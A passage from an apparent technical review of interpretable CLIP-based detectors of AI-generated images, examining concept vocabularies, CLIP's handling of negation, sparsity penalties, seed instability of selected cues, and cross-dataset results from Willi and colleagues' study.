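Zero may not be the middle of the scale. CLIP's image embeddings share a common component, and if it leans towards one pole, it raises or lowers every image's score. If the average photograph scores 0.05 on some cue, an image that scores zero is closer to the negative pole than the average photograph is. This offset cancels when Willi and colleagues correlate cue scores with the linear detector's logit, or compare a real photograph with its synthetic counterpart. It doesn't cancel in the gated concept model, which multiplies the raw score by a weight.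 With a weight of 15, an offset of 0.05 would add 0.75 to the logit of every image whose gate is open, and this would appear in the explanation as part of the named cue's contribution.

### Approval mixed into the axes

Many photographic opposites also contrast good with bad, since people praise pictures for sharp detail, balanced saturation and the absence of glitches. *Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (2023) extends CLIP-IQA with prompts that state both contrasts, such as "This is a good photo because it is sharp." and "This is a bad photo because it is blurred.", and uses similar pairs for noise and brightness. Subtracting the second prompt from the first gives an axis that contrasts good with bad as well as sharp with blurred, and the noise and brightness axes include the same good-bad contrast.

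Suppose each axis consists in equal parts of approval and the property it is named after, and the properties are unrelated to each other. Any two axes would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. An image that CLIP associates with praise would score higher on every axis, even if it were no sharper or cleaner than another image.

A vocabulary of opposites need not be this repetitive. An and colleagues found an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.06 among their 732 word axes. But those axes covered the whole language, including pairs such as "exogenous" and "endogenous", whereas the 168 attributes all concern photographs. Willi and colleagues describe their cue directions as overlapping, so the higher scores they find for synthetic images on several flattering cues may partly reflect one general impression of polish.

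### Does CLIP understand "no glitch artifacts"?

This pair depends entirely on the word "no", and CLIP handles negation badly. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested several encoders on photographs with four captions each, only one of which was correct. When the correct caption described what was in the picture, a small version of CLIP chose it 69.1% of the time. When the correct caption described only what was absent, CLIP chose it 6.8% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. In one example, CLIP chose "No tennis racket is present in this image" over a correct caption about an absent car. CLIP seems to favor captions that name an object in the picture, even when they say the object is absent.

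Larger encoders were no better. A larger version of CLIP, closely related to the one Willi and colleagues use, got 38.0% of all the questions right, compared with 39.3% for the small version. The larger version of SigLIP 2, a newer encoder from Google, got 25.1%.

CLIP's text encoder does represent negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's inner layers to tell negated captions from ordinary ones. At the fourth layer, its accuracy was at least 99%. But when they searched 25,000 photographs with short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, the top result satisfied the whole query only 45% of the time. Shifting the text embeddings along the negation direction raised this to 54%.

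They attribute the failure to how CLIP learns. Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks (at most 0.7% of training captions do, according to *Not Just What's There*, 2026), and a training batch almost never contains both a caption and its negation. CLIP can therefore match pictures to captions well by relying mainly on the content words.

For the glitch pair, this suggests that the two prompts have similar embeddings, and that rescaling magnifies whatever small difference the word "no" makes. That difference might point away from glitches, as intended, or it might reflect the kind of caption in which people write "no". In the second case, other cues built the same way would share it. These experiments mostly concerned absent objects, not image defects, so they don't show which explanation is right for glitches. A direct test would add glitches to some photographs and check whether the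 cue score falls.

Replacing the encoder may not help. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports that models trained to handle one type of negation, such as captions that deny something visible, can do worse than the original CLIP on captions that correctly state an absence. Pokhrel and colleagues had more success by avoiding negation and instead measuring the evidence that an object is present. They flip this measurement around a reference value, so that strong evidence for a chair counts against "no chair". This raised the small CLIP's accuracy on captions about absences from 6.8% to 68.1%. They caution that weak evidence for an object doesn't prove its absence, since the object may be small or hidden.

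### A phrase means what the encoder learned

Plain affirmative phrases can also fail. Cai and colleagues used five encoders to embed the synthetic images of Chameleon, a benchmark of realistic AI-generated pictures, and compared the images with candidate phrases. The phrases described origin, such as "AI generated", "fake", "real" and "genuine", described content, such as "sunset" and "modern design", or named a source, such as "Midjourney". For each encoder, they recorded the phrase with the highest average similarity to the images.

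| Encoder | Nearest phrase | Accuracy with random starting weights | Accuracy with weights from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | AI generated | 90.0% | 94.7% |
| MoEViE | AI generated | 87.5% | 97.0% |
| MetaCLIP2 | AI generated | 84.6% | higher |
| OpenCLIP | modern design | 69.2% | 61.3% |
| SigLIP2 | genuine | 86.8% | 86.8% |

The last two columns show the accuracy of linear detectors, averaged over online images and standard benchmarks. Starting from the embeddings of "AI generated" and "a real photo" helped only with the three encoders that already placed synthetic images nearest to "AI generated". Cai and colleagues suggest that the training data explain the difference. OpenCLIP and SigLIP2 learned from collections published in 2022 and 2023, while the other three used later web data, which probably include more images captioned as AI-generated.

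Five encoders are too few to establish that explanation. The test also looked only at synthetic images, so a phrase could rank first because it is close to images of every kind. This is unlikely for Perception Encoder and MoEViE, because comparing each image with "AI generated" and "a real photo", without any training, classified 86.5% and 91.6% of the online images correctly, respectively.

The SigLIP2 result shows a risk in building a vocabulary. If synthetic images lie nearest to "genuine", a cue built from "genuine" and "fake" could give them high scores for genuineness. A detector could still use this cue by weighting "genuine" as evidence that an image is synthetic, but its explanation would confuse the user.

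Willi and colleagues use OpenAI's original CLIP, which was not among the five encoders. Its training data predate the diffusion models that made the synthetic images in two of their three datasets. CLIP's representation of "glitch artifacts" therefore depends on pictures that people captioned with such words before 2021. Those pictures may have shown corrupted video frames and deliberate glitch art more often than the flaws of an image generator.

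## What does the sparsity penalty do, and does it pick the same concepts each time?

The sparsity penalty determines how many of the available concepts appear in an explanation. With the prior α at 0.0001, a fully open gate adds about 9.2β to the loss, so opening it reduces the total loss only if the classification loss falls by more than that.

The possible gain shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, its classification loss is −ln p, and no concept can bring that below zero. Above a certain p, even a perfect extra concept would cost more than it saves:

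| Sparsity weight β | Cost of one open gate | Highest p at which another gate can still be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 99.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 91.2% |

This is only a rough guide, because it treats each image separately, whereas all images share the weights that open the gates. Still, it shows that a larger β removes both uninformative concepts and informative ones that would merely confirm a verdict. An explanation may therefore list one cue when several supported the same verdict.

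### Penalties on size, number and probability

The best-known way to make a model sparse is the L1 penalty, which adds λ|w| to the loss for every weight w. Linear regression with this penalty is called the lasso. The penalty pulls a weight of 0.01 toward zero as hard as it pulls a weight of 10, so weak weights end up at exactly zero, while strong ones shrink but stay nonzero.

An L0 penalty instead adds the same amount for every nonzero weight, whatever its size, so it doesn't shrink the weights that remain (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017, *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*). But gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of nonzero weights, because a count has no slope to follow, and trying every subset of 168 concepts would mean training about 10⁵⁰ models.

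Their solution starts from the continuous gate that Maddison and colleagues introduced, which can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. They stretch its range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clip the result to lie between 0 and 1, so any value below zero becomes exactly 0. The penalty on this "Hard Concrete" gate is the probability that it isn't zero. At test time they remove the randomness. A gate with an underlying probability below 8.3% is then fully closed, one above 91.7% is fully open, and one in between lets part of the score through.

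Panousis and Marcos built versions of the gated concept model with L1, Hard Concrete and Bernoulli gates (the on-off gates with the divergence penalty). The L1 gate is a deterministic sigmoid between 0 and 1, and its penalty is proportional to its value. The model can therefore reduce the penalty without changing its output, because a gate of 0.1 with a tenfold weight contributes as much as a gate of 1 but incurs a tenth of the penalty. Panousis and Marcos remove this advantage by retraining the class weights on thresholded gates.

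The next table compares the penalties under their settings. The percentages are shares of what a fully open gate would cost.

| Gate | What the penalty measures | Cost at 0.01 | Cost at 0.5 | Behaviour near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | the gate's value | 1% | 50% | shrinks but never quite reaches zero |
| Hard Concrete (relaxed L0) | the probability that the gate isn't zero | 1.3% | 56% | reaches exactly zero |
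| Bernoulli | the divergence from the prior α | 0.4% | 42% | its probability is pulled towards α, not zero; the sampled gate is 0 or 1 |

The penalties rise in a similar way, so it isn't surprising that the three kinds of gate reached similar accuracy when they left a similar number of concepts active. But the number of active concepts differed between their best settings, meaning those that best balanced accuracy, sparsity and correct concepts among the ones Panousis and Marcos tried. On the bird images of CUB, with the larger CLIP encoder, the L1 model had about 8 active concepts per image and was 69% accurate, the Bernoulli model had 14 and was 76% accurate, and the Hard Concrete model had 51 and was 83% accurate. Panousis and Marcos describe these results as indicative. The number of active concepts probably depends at least as much on the strength of the penalty as on its type.

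Learning which concepts to keep made a much bigger difference. When Panousis and Marcos kept the 16 concepts with the highest CLIP scores for each image, accuracy was only 34%. The gates select concepts that help predict the label, which aren't necessarily the ones that best describe the image.

### Fewer concepts, larger weights

Willi and colleagues varied β on SynthCLIC, their dataset of real photographs and matching synthetic images, and trained five models with different random seeds at each setting. At β = 0.00001, an average of 72.6 concepts were active per image and mAP was 0.84. At 0.0001, the average fell to 13.7 and mAP peaked at 0.88. At 0.01, the average was only 0.2 and mAP fell back to 0.84. They recommend values between 0.0001 and 0.0003.

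The results table for the sweep omits the vocabulary's name, but it was probably TextSpan, a general list of 3,498 image descriptions. In the main experiments, TextSpan gave an mAP of 0.88 on SynthCLIC, while the 168 pairs of opposites gave 0.85. The sweep also reached 0.88 at the same β, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds. The vocabulary matters because 13.7 active concepts would be 8% of the opposites but only 0.4% of TextSpan.

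The strongest penalty left hardly any concepts and reduced mAP only a little, but the largest class weight grew from 6 to 51 as the penalty increased. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gates, and little else in training discourages large weights. A model can therefore make up for closed gates by giving more weight to the remaining concepts.

Large weights make a verdict sensitive to small errors in CLIP's scores. With a weight of 6, an error of 0.05 in one score changes the logit by 0.3, enough to move a probability from 50% to 57%. With a weight of 51, the same error changes the logit by about 2.6, enough to move it from 50% to 93%. The explanation with the larger weight is shorter, but it depends more on whether CLIP scored one phrase correctly.

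An average of 0.2 also means that at least 80% of the images had no active concept. If the gates are strictly binary, all those images get a logit of 0 and the detector can't rank them against each other. The mAP may still be high because the detector opened one gate for every real photograph and none for synthetic images. Real photographs make up 20% of the test set, so such a detector would average exactly 0.2 active concepts and could rank the images very well, but it would list no concepts to explain its score for any synthetic image. Alternatively, gates too weak to count as active may still have contributed to the scores, in which case the list of active concepts leaves out part of the calculation.

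Willi and colleagues therefore call the number of active concepts only an approximate measure of how complex an explanation is. A report would be more informative if it also gave the size of the weights and the share of images with no active concept.

### Similar accuracy, different concepts

A random seed sets the starting weights and the random draws during training. If an explanation reflects something stable about synthetic images, it shouldn't change much with a different seed.

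Willi and colleagues compared the 30 highest-ranked concepts from different seeds using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of concepts on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was about 0.24, or about 12 shared concepts out of 30. Two random lists of 30 from the 168 pairs of opposites would share about five, for an index of 0.10. The lists therefore overlap more than chance would predict, but most of the concepts on a list change with the seed.

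Detection performance barely changed across seeds, with a standard deviation in mAP of only 0.01 at the best setting in the sweep. Panousis and Marcos also retrained their Bernoulli model on CUB with five seeds. Accuracy varied by at most 0.6 percentage points, and the average number of active concepts varied by about 0.3. They conclude that random variation in training doesn't explain their findings. That is reasonable for accuracy and sparsity, but both can stay the same even if every seed selects different concepts.

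A low Jaccard index can also exaggerate the disagreement. If one list has "sharp detail" where another has "crisp texture", the index treats them as completely different, just as it would "sharp detail" and "heavy vignetting". Concepts ranked around thirtieth may also be nearly tied, so small changes move them on and off the list.

### Choosing between two nearly identical cues

Suppose "sharp detail" and "crisp texture" always get the same score, and one image scores 0.1 on both. The detector works best if sharpness contributes 1.0 to that image's logit. The two weights then have to add up to 10, but any split of that total gives the same prediction.

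| Weights | Contribution | L1 cost | Cost of open gates | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.0 | 10λ | 9.2β | 100 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.0 | 10λ | 18.4β | 50 |
| 0 and 10 | 1.0 | 10λ | 9.2β | 100 |

The L1 penalty doesn't favour any of the three. The gate penalty favours using only one cue, but it doesn't matter which. Only a penalty on squared weights would favour splitting the weight equally between the cues, and that would make the list longer.

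Small differences in the initial weights can determine which concept the model keeps. If "sharp detail" starts with a slightly more useful weight, training increases it. Keeping "crisp texture" then improves the fit by less than its open gate adds to the penalty, so the gate closes. With another seed, the reverse could happen. A user would see a different explanation for the same image, although the two models would give it the same score.

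Statisticians have long observed this with the lasso, and Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved it for a simple case. In that case, an outcome depends on a hidden variable and, slightly less, on an independent variable that the researcher can observe. The researcher also has two almost perfect measurements of the hidden variable. With enough data, the first two variables that the lasso selects are almost always the independent one and one of the two measurements. Each measurement has about a one-in-two chance of being selected, and more data does not settle the choice because either one is good enough.

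The proof covers linear regression, where the selection changes because the data sample changes. Willi and colleagues kept the dataset and changed the seed, and their gated model is more complicated than the lasso. The theorem therefore doesn't predict their Jaccard index of 0.24, but the same kind of redundancy could produce it. For example, if every useful cue belonged to a group of interchangeable cues and each seed picked one per group, lists that share 12 of 30 concepts would correspond to groups of two or three cues. One could test this by checking whether the concepts that differ between seeds have closely correlated scores.

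Selection can be unstable even when the vocabulary is small. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) points out that Faletto and Bien's example needs only three variables, although researchers usually discuss the problem for very large sets.

Swapping one synonym for another may do little harm, but correlated cues can differ in meaning. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) notes that the lasso may fail to distinguish a relevant variable from a strongly correlated but irrelevant one. If synthetic images in a dataset tend to be both sharp and centrally framed, a detector could list framing when the relevant cue is sharpness. An operator who tried to correct the detector by changing the framing of photographs would then be changing the wrong cue.

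### Does orthogonality produce stable cues?

Instead of selecting from overlapping cues, one could train a detector to find several directions that don't overlap. Willi and colleagues tried this with a variant of their linear detector, which first reduces the 1,024 numbers from CLIP to eight and then adds these up with learned weights:

z = hᵀW₁w₂ + b

Each of the eight columns of W₁ is an axis, and an image's value on an axis is its activation. Each axis was meant to correspond to a recognisable property. The detector is still linear, because multiplying W₁ by w₂ in advance gives a single direction, called the effective direction.

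"Not overlapping" can refer to the axes or to their activations. The weight penalty adds the squared size of I − W₁ᵀW₁ to the loss, where I is the identity matrix, and this pushes the columns of W₁ to be at right angles. The activation penalty uses I − ĀᵀĀ instead, where Ā contains the activations for a batch of images, with each axis scaled to length 1.

Two axes can be at right angles and still measure nearly the same thing. Suppose one axis uses only the first number in an embedding and another uses only the second. If the two numbers rise and fall together across the images, the axes' activations will too. The correlation between activations matters more for interpretation than the angle between the axes.

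Willi and colleagues trained the detector on SynthCLIC with each penalty and with neither. In the table, perfect orthogonality would score 0. For the activations, eight axes that all measured the same thing would score 7.48.

| Penalty | mAP | Error in weight orthogonality | Error in activation orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.92 | 2.25 | 6.81 |
| on activations | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
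| on weights | 0.92 | 0.00 | 2.64 |

Without a penalty, the eight axes were nearly copies of one another. The activation penalty separated them almost completely, while the weight penalty separated them only partly, even though it made the weights perfectly orthogonal. Neither penalty changed mAP, which suggests that the extra axes weren't needed for detection. Varying the number of axes from 2 to 16 also made little difference on SynthCLIC.

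The separated axes still weren't reproducible. Willi and colleagues trained the eight-axis detector five times and paired the most similar axes between runs. They measured similarity with a cosine that accounts for how the embeddings vary, so it reflects how closely two axes agree in the scores they give images. They also compared cue profiles, which record how strongly each of the 168 cues rises and falls with an axis's score.

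| What was compared between runs | Cosine | Rank correlation of cue profiles |
|---|---|---|
| individual axes | 0.289 | 0.119 |
| effective direction of the eight axes | 0.963 | 0.979 |
| plain linear detector | 0.989 | 0.991 |

Training determines the overall direction but not how to divide it into eight parts. Requiring orthogonality doesn't solve this, because perpendicular axes stay perpendicular when rotated together. If w₂ is adjusted to match the rotation, the detector gives every image the same score as before. The classification loss is therefore the same for infinitely many rotations.

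This is easy to overlook. In an earlier version of the paper, Willi and colleagues matched individual axes to phrases and reported that the most important axis on SynthCLIC was closest to "minimalist style" and "framing". They also noticed that detectors trained on different datasets had surprisingly similar axes, and suspected the cause was that they had all started from the same random weights. The later comparison supports that suspicion. In the current version, they interpret the overall direction instead of individual axes.

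The plain linear detector's cue profile is much more reproducible than the concept model's list because it keeps redundant cues. If sharp detail and crisp texture rise and fall together, both correlate with the detector's score, and both stay in the profile. The drawback is that the profile consists of 168 overlapping correlations instead of a short list of contributions.

### Making explanations more stable

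Because the lists are unstable, Willi and colleagues interpret recurring families of cues, such as artefacts from image processing, rather than individual concepts. This makes sense if lists from different seeds differ mostly by near-synonyms. But someone has to define the families, and it is easy to find common themes in two lists after reading them. Broad families also almost guarantee agreement. If the vocabulary had only six families of similar size, nearly any 30 concepts would include all six. A fairer test would define the families in advance, for example by grouping cues whose scores correlate, and compare the agreement between seeds with the agreement between randomly drawn lists.

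*Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) points out that the lasso and many similar methods return a single set of variables, with no indication of how uncertain the selection is. Training several models and counting how often each concept appears would at least show that uncertainty, but counting has a serious flaw, which statisticians call vote-splitting. If ten cues measure sharpness equally well and each model selects one of them, each cue appears in only about 10% of the models. A weaker cue with no substitutes might appear in all of them and look far more important.

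Faletto and Bien showed this in a simulation with 100 variables. Ten were good measurements of one important hidden variable, ten had weaker effects of their own, and the rest were noise. They repeatedly ran the lasso on random halves of the data and counted how often it selected each variable. It selected many of the weak variables more often than the good measurements, although any one of the good measurements would have been the best single choice for prediction.

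Their remedy is to count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a group. In the sharpness example, the group would then score close to 100%. They replace each important group with an average of its members, which also improves prediction because the errors in the individual measurements partly cancel. A concept model could do the same by averaging the scores for "sharp detail" and "crisp texture" into a single sharpness concept.

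These counts describe what training tends to produce, but an operator uses one particular model. If "crisp texture" has a large weight in that model, it contributed to the model's score, even if runs with other seeds rarely select it. The operator could instead average the scores of several models, but the explanation would then have to include the concepts from all of them.

One can also remove near-duplicate concepts before training. When Semenov and colleagues build a vocabulary automatically, they delete any concept whose text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of another. This catches different wordings of the same idea, but two phrases with different meanings can still have closely correlated scores in a particular dataset. Similarly, in the eight-axis experiment, even perpendicular axes could have correlated activations. Comparing concept scores across the training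 images would therefore be a better way to find duplicates, and the check should be repeated for each new dataset. A strict cutoff would still leave concepts with correlations of 0.7 or 0.8, while a looser one might merge properties that a user wants to keep apart, such as sharpness and framing.

Other remedies change the selection method. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* decorrelates the variables, which makes the lasso's choices more stable. In a concept bottleneck, the transformed variables would be mixtures of cues without simple names. *A Stable Lasso* keeps the original variables and gives each one its own penalty, based on a ranking of predictive power that accounts for correlations. A gated model could also give each concept its own sparsity weight. Different seeds might then agree on "sharp detail" over "crisp texture", but if the two cues predict equally well, that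 agreement would come from the ranking rule, not from evidence in the images.

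## What cues does the method find in detectors of synthetic images?

In a study published in February 2026 and revised in August, Willi and colleagues trained detectors on three image collections, tested each detector on the other collections, and measured which named cues went with a "synthetic" verdict. The cues for recent generators mostly describe polish, such as clean framing and high clarity, while those for older generators mostly describe processing artefacts. When a detector trained on recent images is tested on older ones, it often scores real images as more likely to be synthetic than generated ones.

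### Three image collections

CNNSpot is the oldest of the three. Its synthetic training images all come from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). GANs were the leading image generators before diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The 21 test sets include face swaps and images from GANs and early diffusion models. The full training set has 720,000 images, but Willi and colleagues used only 2,000 because earlier work had found that CLIP-based detectors need few examples.

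SynthBuster+ pairs 1,000 photographs from the RAISE collection with synthetic versions from 13 generators. Nine of the generators were in the original SynthBuster dataset, and Willi and colleagues added four newer ones: Imagen 3, two Flux models and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They noticed that the photographs are somewhat dated, many look overly bright, and outdoor and street scenes dominate. A detector could learn to recognise these photographs instead of synthetic images.

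They built SynthCLIC to reduce that risk. It starts from 2,163 photographs from an image compression competition, some taken by professionals and some with phones. Gemini, Google's multimodal model, described each photograph, and the four newer generators each made an image from the description. Each photograph and its four synthetic versions stay together in either the training or the test set.

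| Collection | Generators | Training images (real / synthetic) | Test images (real / synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | ProGAN in training, 21 sets in testing | 1,000 / 1,000 | 54,970 / 52,980 |
| SynthBuster+ | 13 | 640 / 8,319 | 200 / 2,600 |
| SynthCLIC | 4 | 1,633 / 6,532 | 428 / 1,712 |

In SynthBuster+ and SynthCLIC, each generator has as many test images as there are real photographs, and CNNSpot is balanced overall. Random scores would therefore give an mAP of about 0.5, and ranking every real image above every synthetic one would give about 0.31.

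### Detection within and across collections

Willi and colleagues compared their detectors with two others. The forensic CNN is a convolutional neural network that learns low-level traces directly from pixels. CommunityForensics is an existing detector trained on 2.7 million real images and 2.7 million synthetic ones from 4,803 generators. The table shows mAP. In the first three columns of numbers, each detector was trained and tested on the same collection, except for CommunityForensics, which kept its original training.

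| Detector | CNNSpot | SynthBuster+ | SynthCLIC | From SynthCLIC to CNNSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear detector | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Sparse concept model with opposites | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Forensic CNN | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| CommunityForensics | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.87 | – |

The concept model nearly matches the linear detector on the two older collections but falls behind on SynthCLIC. With the TextSpan vocabulary, it does somewhat better there, at 0.88, though neither vocabulary is better on every collection. The forensic CNN reaches 0.98 on SynthCLIC, so those images contain evidence that both CLIP-based detectors miss.

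All three designs fail when trained on SynthCLIC and tested on CNNSpot. The concept model scores 0.47 and the linear detector 0.42, both below chance, so the bottleneck gave no useful protection against the change of data. The linear detector's results also vary across the other transfers. CF-Eval, in the last column, is the test set that accompanies CommunityForensics.

| Linear detector trained on | SynthCLIC | SynthBuster+ | CNNSpot | CF-Eval |
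|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthCLIC | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| SynthBuster+ | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| CNNSpot | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| all three | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The detector trained on SynthBuster+ ranks its own test images perfectly but scores only 0.61 on SynthCLIC, although it saw all four of SynthCLIC's generators in training. The two datasets use different real photographs, which suggests that the detector mostly learned what the RAISE photographs in SynthBuster+ look like. The detector trained on SynthCLIC scores between 0.95 and 0.98 on the same four generators in SynthBuster+. Its average there falls to 0.79 because it does worse on some generators it never saw in training, such as DALL-E 2 (0.43) and GLIDE (0.57). It does well on DALL-E 3 (0.98) and Midjourney 5 (0.93), which were also absent from its training data.

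On CNNSpot, the same detector scored 0.33 for ProGAN, close to the minimum of 0.31, because it ranked nearly all the ProGAN images as more real than the photographs. Willi and colleagues treat this as a failure to transfer between families of generators, which fits the detector's CF-Eval scores of 0.36 on GANs and 0.87 on latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. But the detector also scored about 0.33 on two versions of an early latent diffusion model in CNNSpot, so the family alone can't explain the reversal. The age and quality of the images may matter more, and so may the real images in each set.

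Training on all three collections removed the reversal and raised the result on CF-Eval to 0.93. CommunityForensics, with thousands of generators, reached 0.99 there.

### What the sparse concept model selected

On CNNSpot, the concept model selected moire (wavy interference patterns) and tiling artifacts, both plausible signs of a GAN. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier findings that GANs often leave checkerboard patterns when they enlarge a small internal image to full size.

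On SynthCLIC, the selected concepts were weaker signs that an image was captured rather than generated, such as scan artifacts and print texture. These names are harder to take literally, because the real photographs come from professional photographers and phones, and few are likely to be scanned prints. CLIP may associate these phrases with grain or slight unevenness, which ordinary digital photographs also have and generators tend to smooth away.

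The concept model uses the score for "print texture" in its decision. This is stronger evidence of use than a correlation, but it doesn't show that print texture itself matters. Willi and colleagues present their list as one representative profile because the selection varies with the random seed.

### Cues that rise and fall with the linear detector's score

The linear detector has no named concepts, so Willi and colleagues correlated its logit with each of the 168 cue scores. They did this separately for real and synthetic images and averaged the two correlations:

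r = ½ [corr(z, c | real) + corr(z, c | synthetic)]

Here z is the logit and c is the cue score. Mixing the classes would have produced misleadingly high correlations. Suppose synthetic images have higher logits than real ones and are also slightly bluer. Blueness would then correlate with the logit across all images, even if the bluer images within each class had no higher logits than the others.

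On SynthCLIC, images with a higher synthetic score tended to have clean framing (a correlation of 0.33), clean low-light rendering (0.31), high clarity (0.26) and smooth long-exposure motion (0.24). Images with a lower score tended to have an instant-film texture (0.30), a documentary look (0.22) and legible text (0.20).

These correlations are modest. Clean framing accounts for about 11% of the variation in the score within a class. The strongest of all 168 cues, with a correlation of 0.46, accounts for about 21%, and the median cue for little more than 1%. These percentages can't be added because the cues overlap. Willi and colleagues conclude that no single cue comes close to describing the score.

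A correlation can also arise without the detector using the cue. SynthCLIC mixes professional photographs with phone pictures. Professionals probably frame their pictures more cleanly, and their cameras probably produce less noise. A detector that responded only to low noise would then give the professional photographs higher synthetic scores, and clean framing would correlate with its logit. The correlations narrow down which properties to test, but testing whether framing affects the score would require changing the framing of some photographs and rerunning the detector.

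### How synthetic versions differ from the originals

The pairs in SynthCLIC allow a different measurement. For each cue, Willi and colleagues subtracted the photograph's score from that of its synthetic version. They then divided the average difference over all 1,712 pairs by the standard deviation of the differences:

d = mean(Δc) / SD(Δc)

The largest shift they report was towards streaked-background panning, at +1.03. (Panning means following a moving subject with the camera so that the background blurs into streaks.) Four other cues appear prominently in both measurements:

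| Cue | Correlation with the synthetic score | Shift from real to synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| clean low-light rendering | +0.31 | +0.90 |
| clean framing | +0.33 | +0.83 |
| documentary look | −0.22 | −0.69 |
| instant-film texture | −0.30 | −0.71 |

If the differences follow a bell curve, a shift of +0.83 means about 80% of the synthetic versions score higher on clean framing than the photographs they are based on. The shift of −0.71 means about 76% score lower on instant-film texture.

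This measurement doesn't involve the detector. The shifts show which cues could help separate the two classes, but a detector might ignore any of them, especially where several cues carry the same information. The two measurements agree on the four cues in the table, which makes those cues better candidates than either measurement would alone. However, both use the same cue scores, so if CLIP mislabels something as "clean framing", both will contain the same error.

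The panning result looks like such a mistake. Each synthetic version follows a description of its photograph, so most of them are unlikely to show a moving subject that the original lacked. CLIP may instead be responding to smooth backgrounds or to a subject that stands out clearly. The correlation with smooth long-exposure motion could have the same cause.

The pairing also controls for content only approximately. A description of a street scene is unlikely to mention a bin at the edge of the picture, so a generator that works from the description may leave it out. Some of the shift towards clean framing could therefore come from how Gemini describes photographs, and might not appear if a generator edited the photographs directly.

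### Different training data, different cues

Willi and colleagues also compared what detectors learn from different collections. The original linear detector works outside the shared space, so for each collection they trained three more inside it, where a detector's weights can be compared directly with phrases. On SynthCLIC, the new detectors ranked the cues much as the original did, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

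The adjusted cosine used to compare training runs also measures how similar the learned directions are across training datasets. The directions from detectors trained on SynthCLIC and CNNSpot had a cosine of −0.21, so they were slightly more opposed than aligned. The direction from the SynthBuster+ detector had positive cosines with both, 0.31 with SynthCLIC and 0.35 with CNNSpot.

Willi and colleagues then subtracted one detector's direction from the other's and measured the difference along the cue directions. Processing and artefact cues dominated on the CNNSpot side, and photographic, optical and grain cues on the SynthCLIC side. This comparison uses the learned weights, so it is closer to the decision than the paired shifts are. But it shows only where the two detectors differ, so if both relied heavily on sharpness, for example, that cue would cancel out. Real and synthetic images in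 CNNSpot are also so easy to separate that many directions work almost equally well, and the exact cue profile of the one learned in training may mean little.

The best evidence that polish matters comes from testing the SynthCLIC detector on CNNSpot images. Its cue profile resembles the one on SynthCLIC, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but its ranking reverses, so it tends to score real images as more likely to be synthetic than the synthetic ones. This would be expected if the detector treats polish as a sign of synthesis. The Flux and Imagen pictures in SynthCLIC look more polished than the photographs, while many synthetic images in CNNSpot have low resolution and visible flaws, which makes the real photographs look more polished. A detector that had learned a general trace of image generation should not have reversed its ranking.

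This prediction could have failed, which makes it more convincing than a list of correlations. But properties other than polish could also explain the reversal, and resolution is an obvious one. Any property that distinguishes recent synthetic images from photographs in one direction, and older synthetic images in the other, would produce the same result.

### From "rely on" to "correspond to"

Willi and colleagues wrote in their first abstract that CLIP-based detectors "primarily rely on" high-level photographic attributes. In the August abstract, they report that higher synthetic scores "correspond to" cleaner and more polished images, and in the text they describe their cue results as descriptive profiles rather than causal explanations.

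The wording changed because the evidence now comes from within-class correlations, which are more reproducible than the unstable individual axes used before. But a reproducible correlation doesn't establish that the detector uses the cue, because a confounded correlation can also come out the same on every run.

The word "primarily" also implied that the detectors don't use traces specific to a generator. The vocabulary has few phrases that could describe such traces, so the method could hardly have found them. The measurements support only the weaker, revised claim.

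### Polish or processing traces?

*Defake-o3* (2026), which trains a detector to explain its verdicts, also notes that recent generators often produce highly polished images, while real photographs vary widely. It treats polish as a shortcut that a detector should not learn, so its training set combines 8,000 synthetic images with 8,000 real photographs selected to have matching aesthetic scores. Avoiding this shortcut seems right for a detector in public use, because good professional photographs are polished too, and someone who wants to deceive can ask a generator for a badly framed snapshot.

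Experiments also suggest that CLIP-based detectors don't need low-level traces. Cozzolino and colleagues found that CLIP's features are partly independent of the low-level features in earlier detectors. In a test that Willi and colleagues cite, researchers passed real photographs through an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds an image and leaves a fingerprint like a generator's. Conventional detectors failed on these images, but CLIP-based detectors remained effective.

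Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with newer encoders. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion contain an autoencoder that turns their internal representation into pixels. Passing a real photograph through it leaves the content and framing almost unchanged but adds the autoencoder's trace. Linear detectors on four recent encoders labelled at most 17% of these images "synthetic", and usually less than 8%. A specialised detector trained on such reconstructions detected 68% to nearly 100% of them. The trace alone was evidently not enough for the linear detectors, though they may still respond to traces from other stages of generation.

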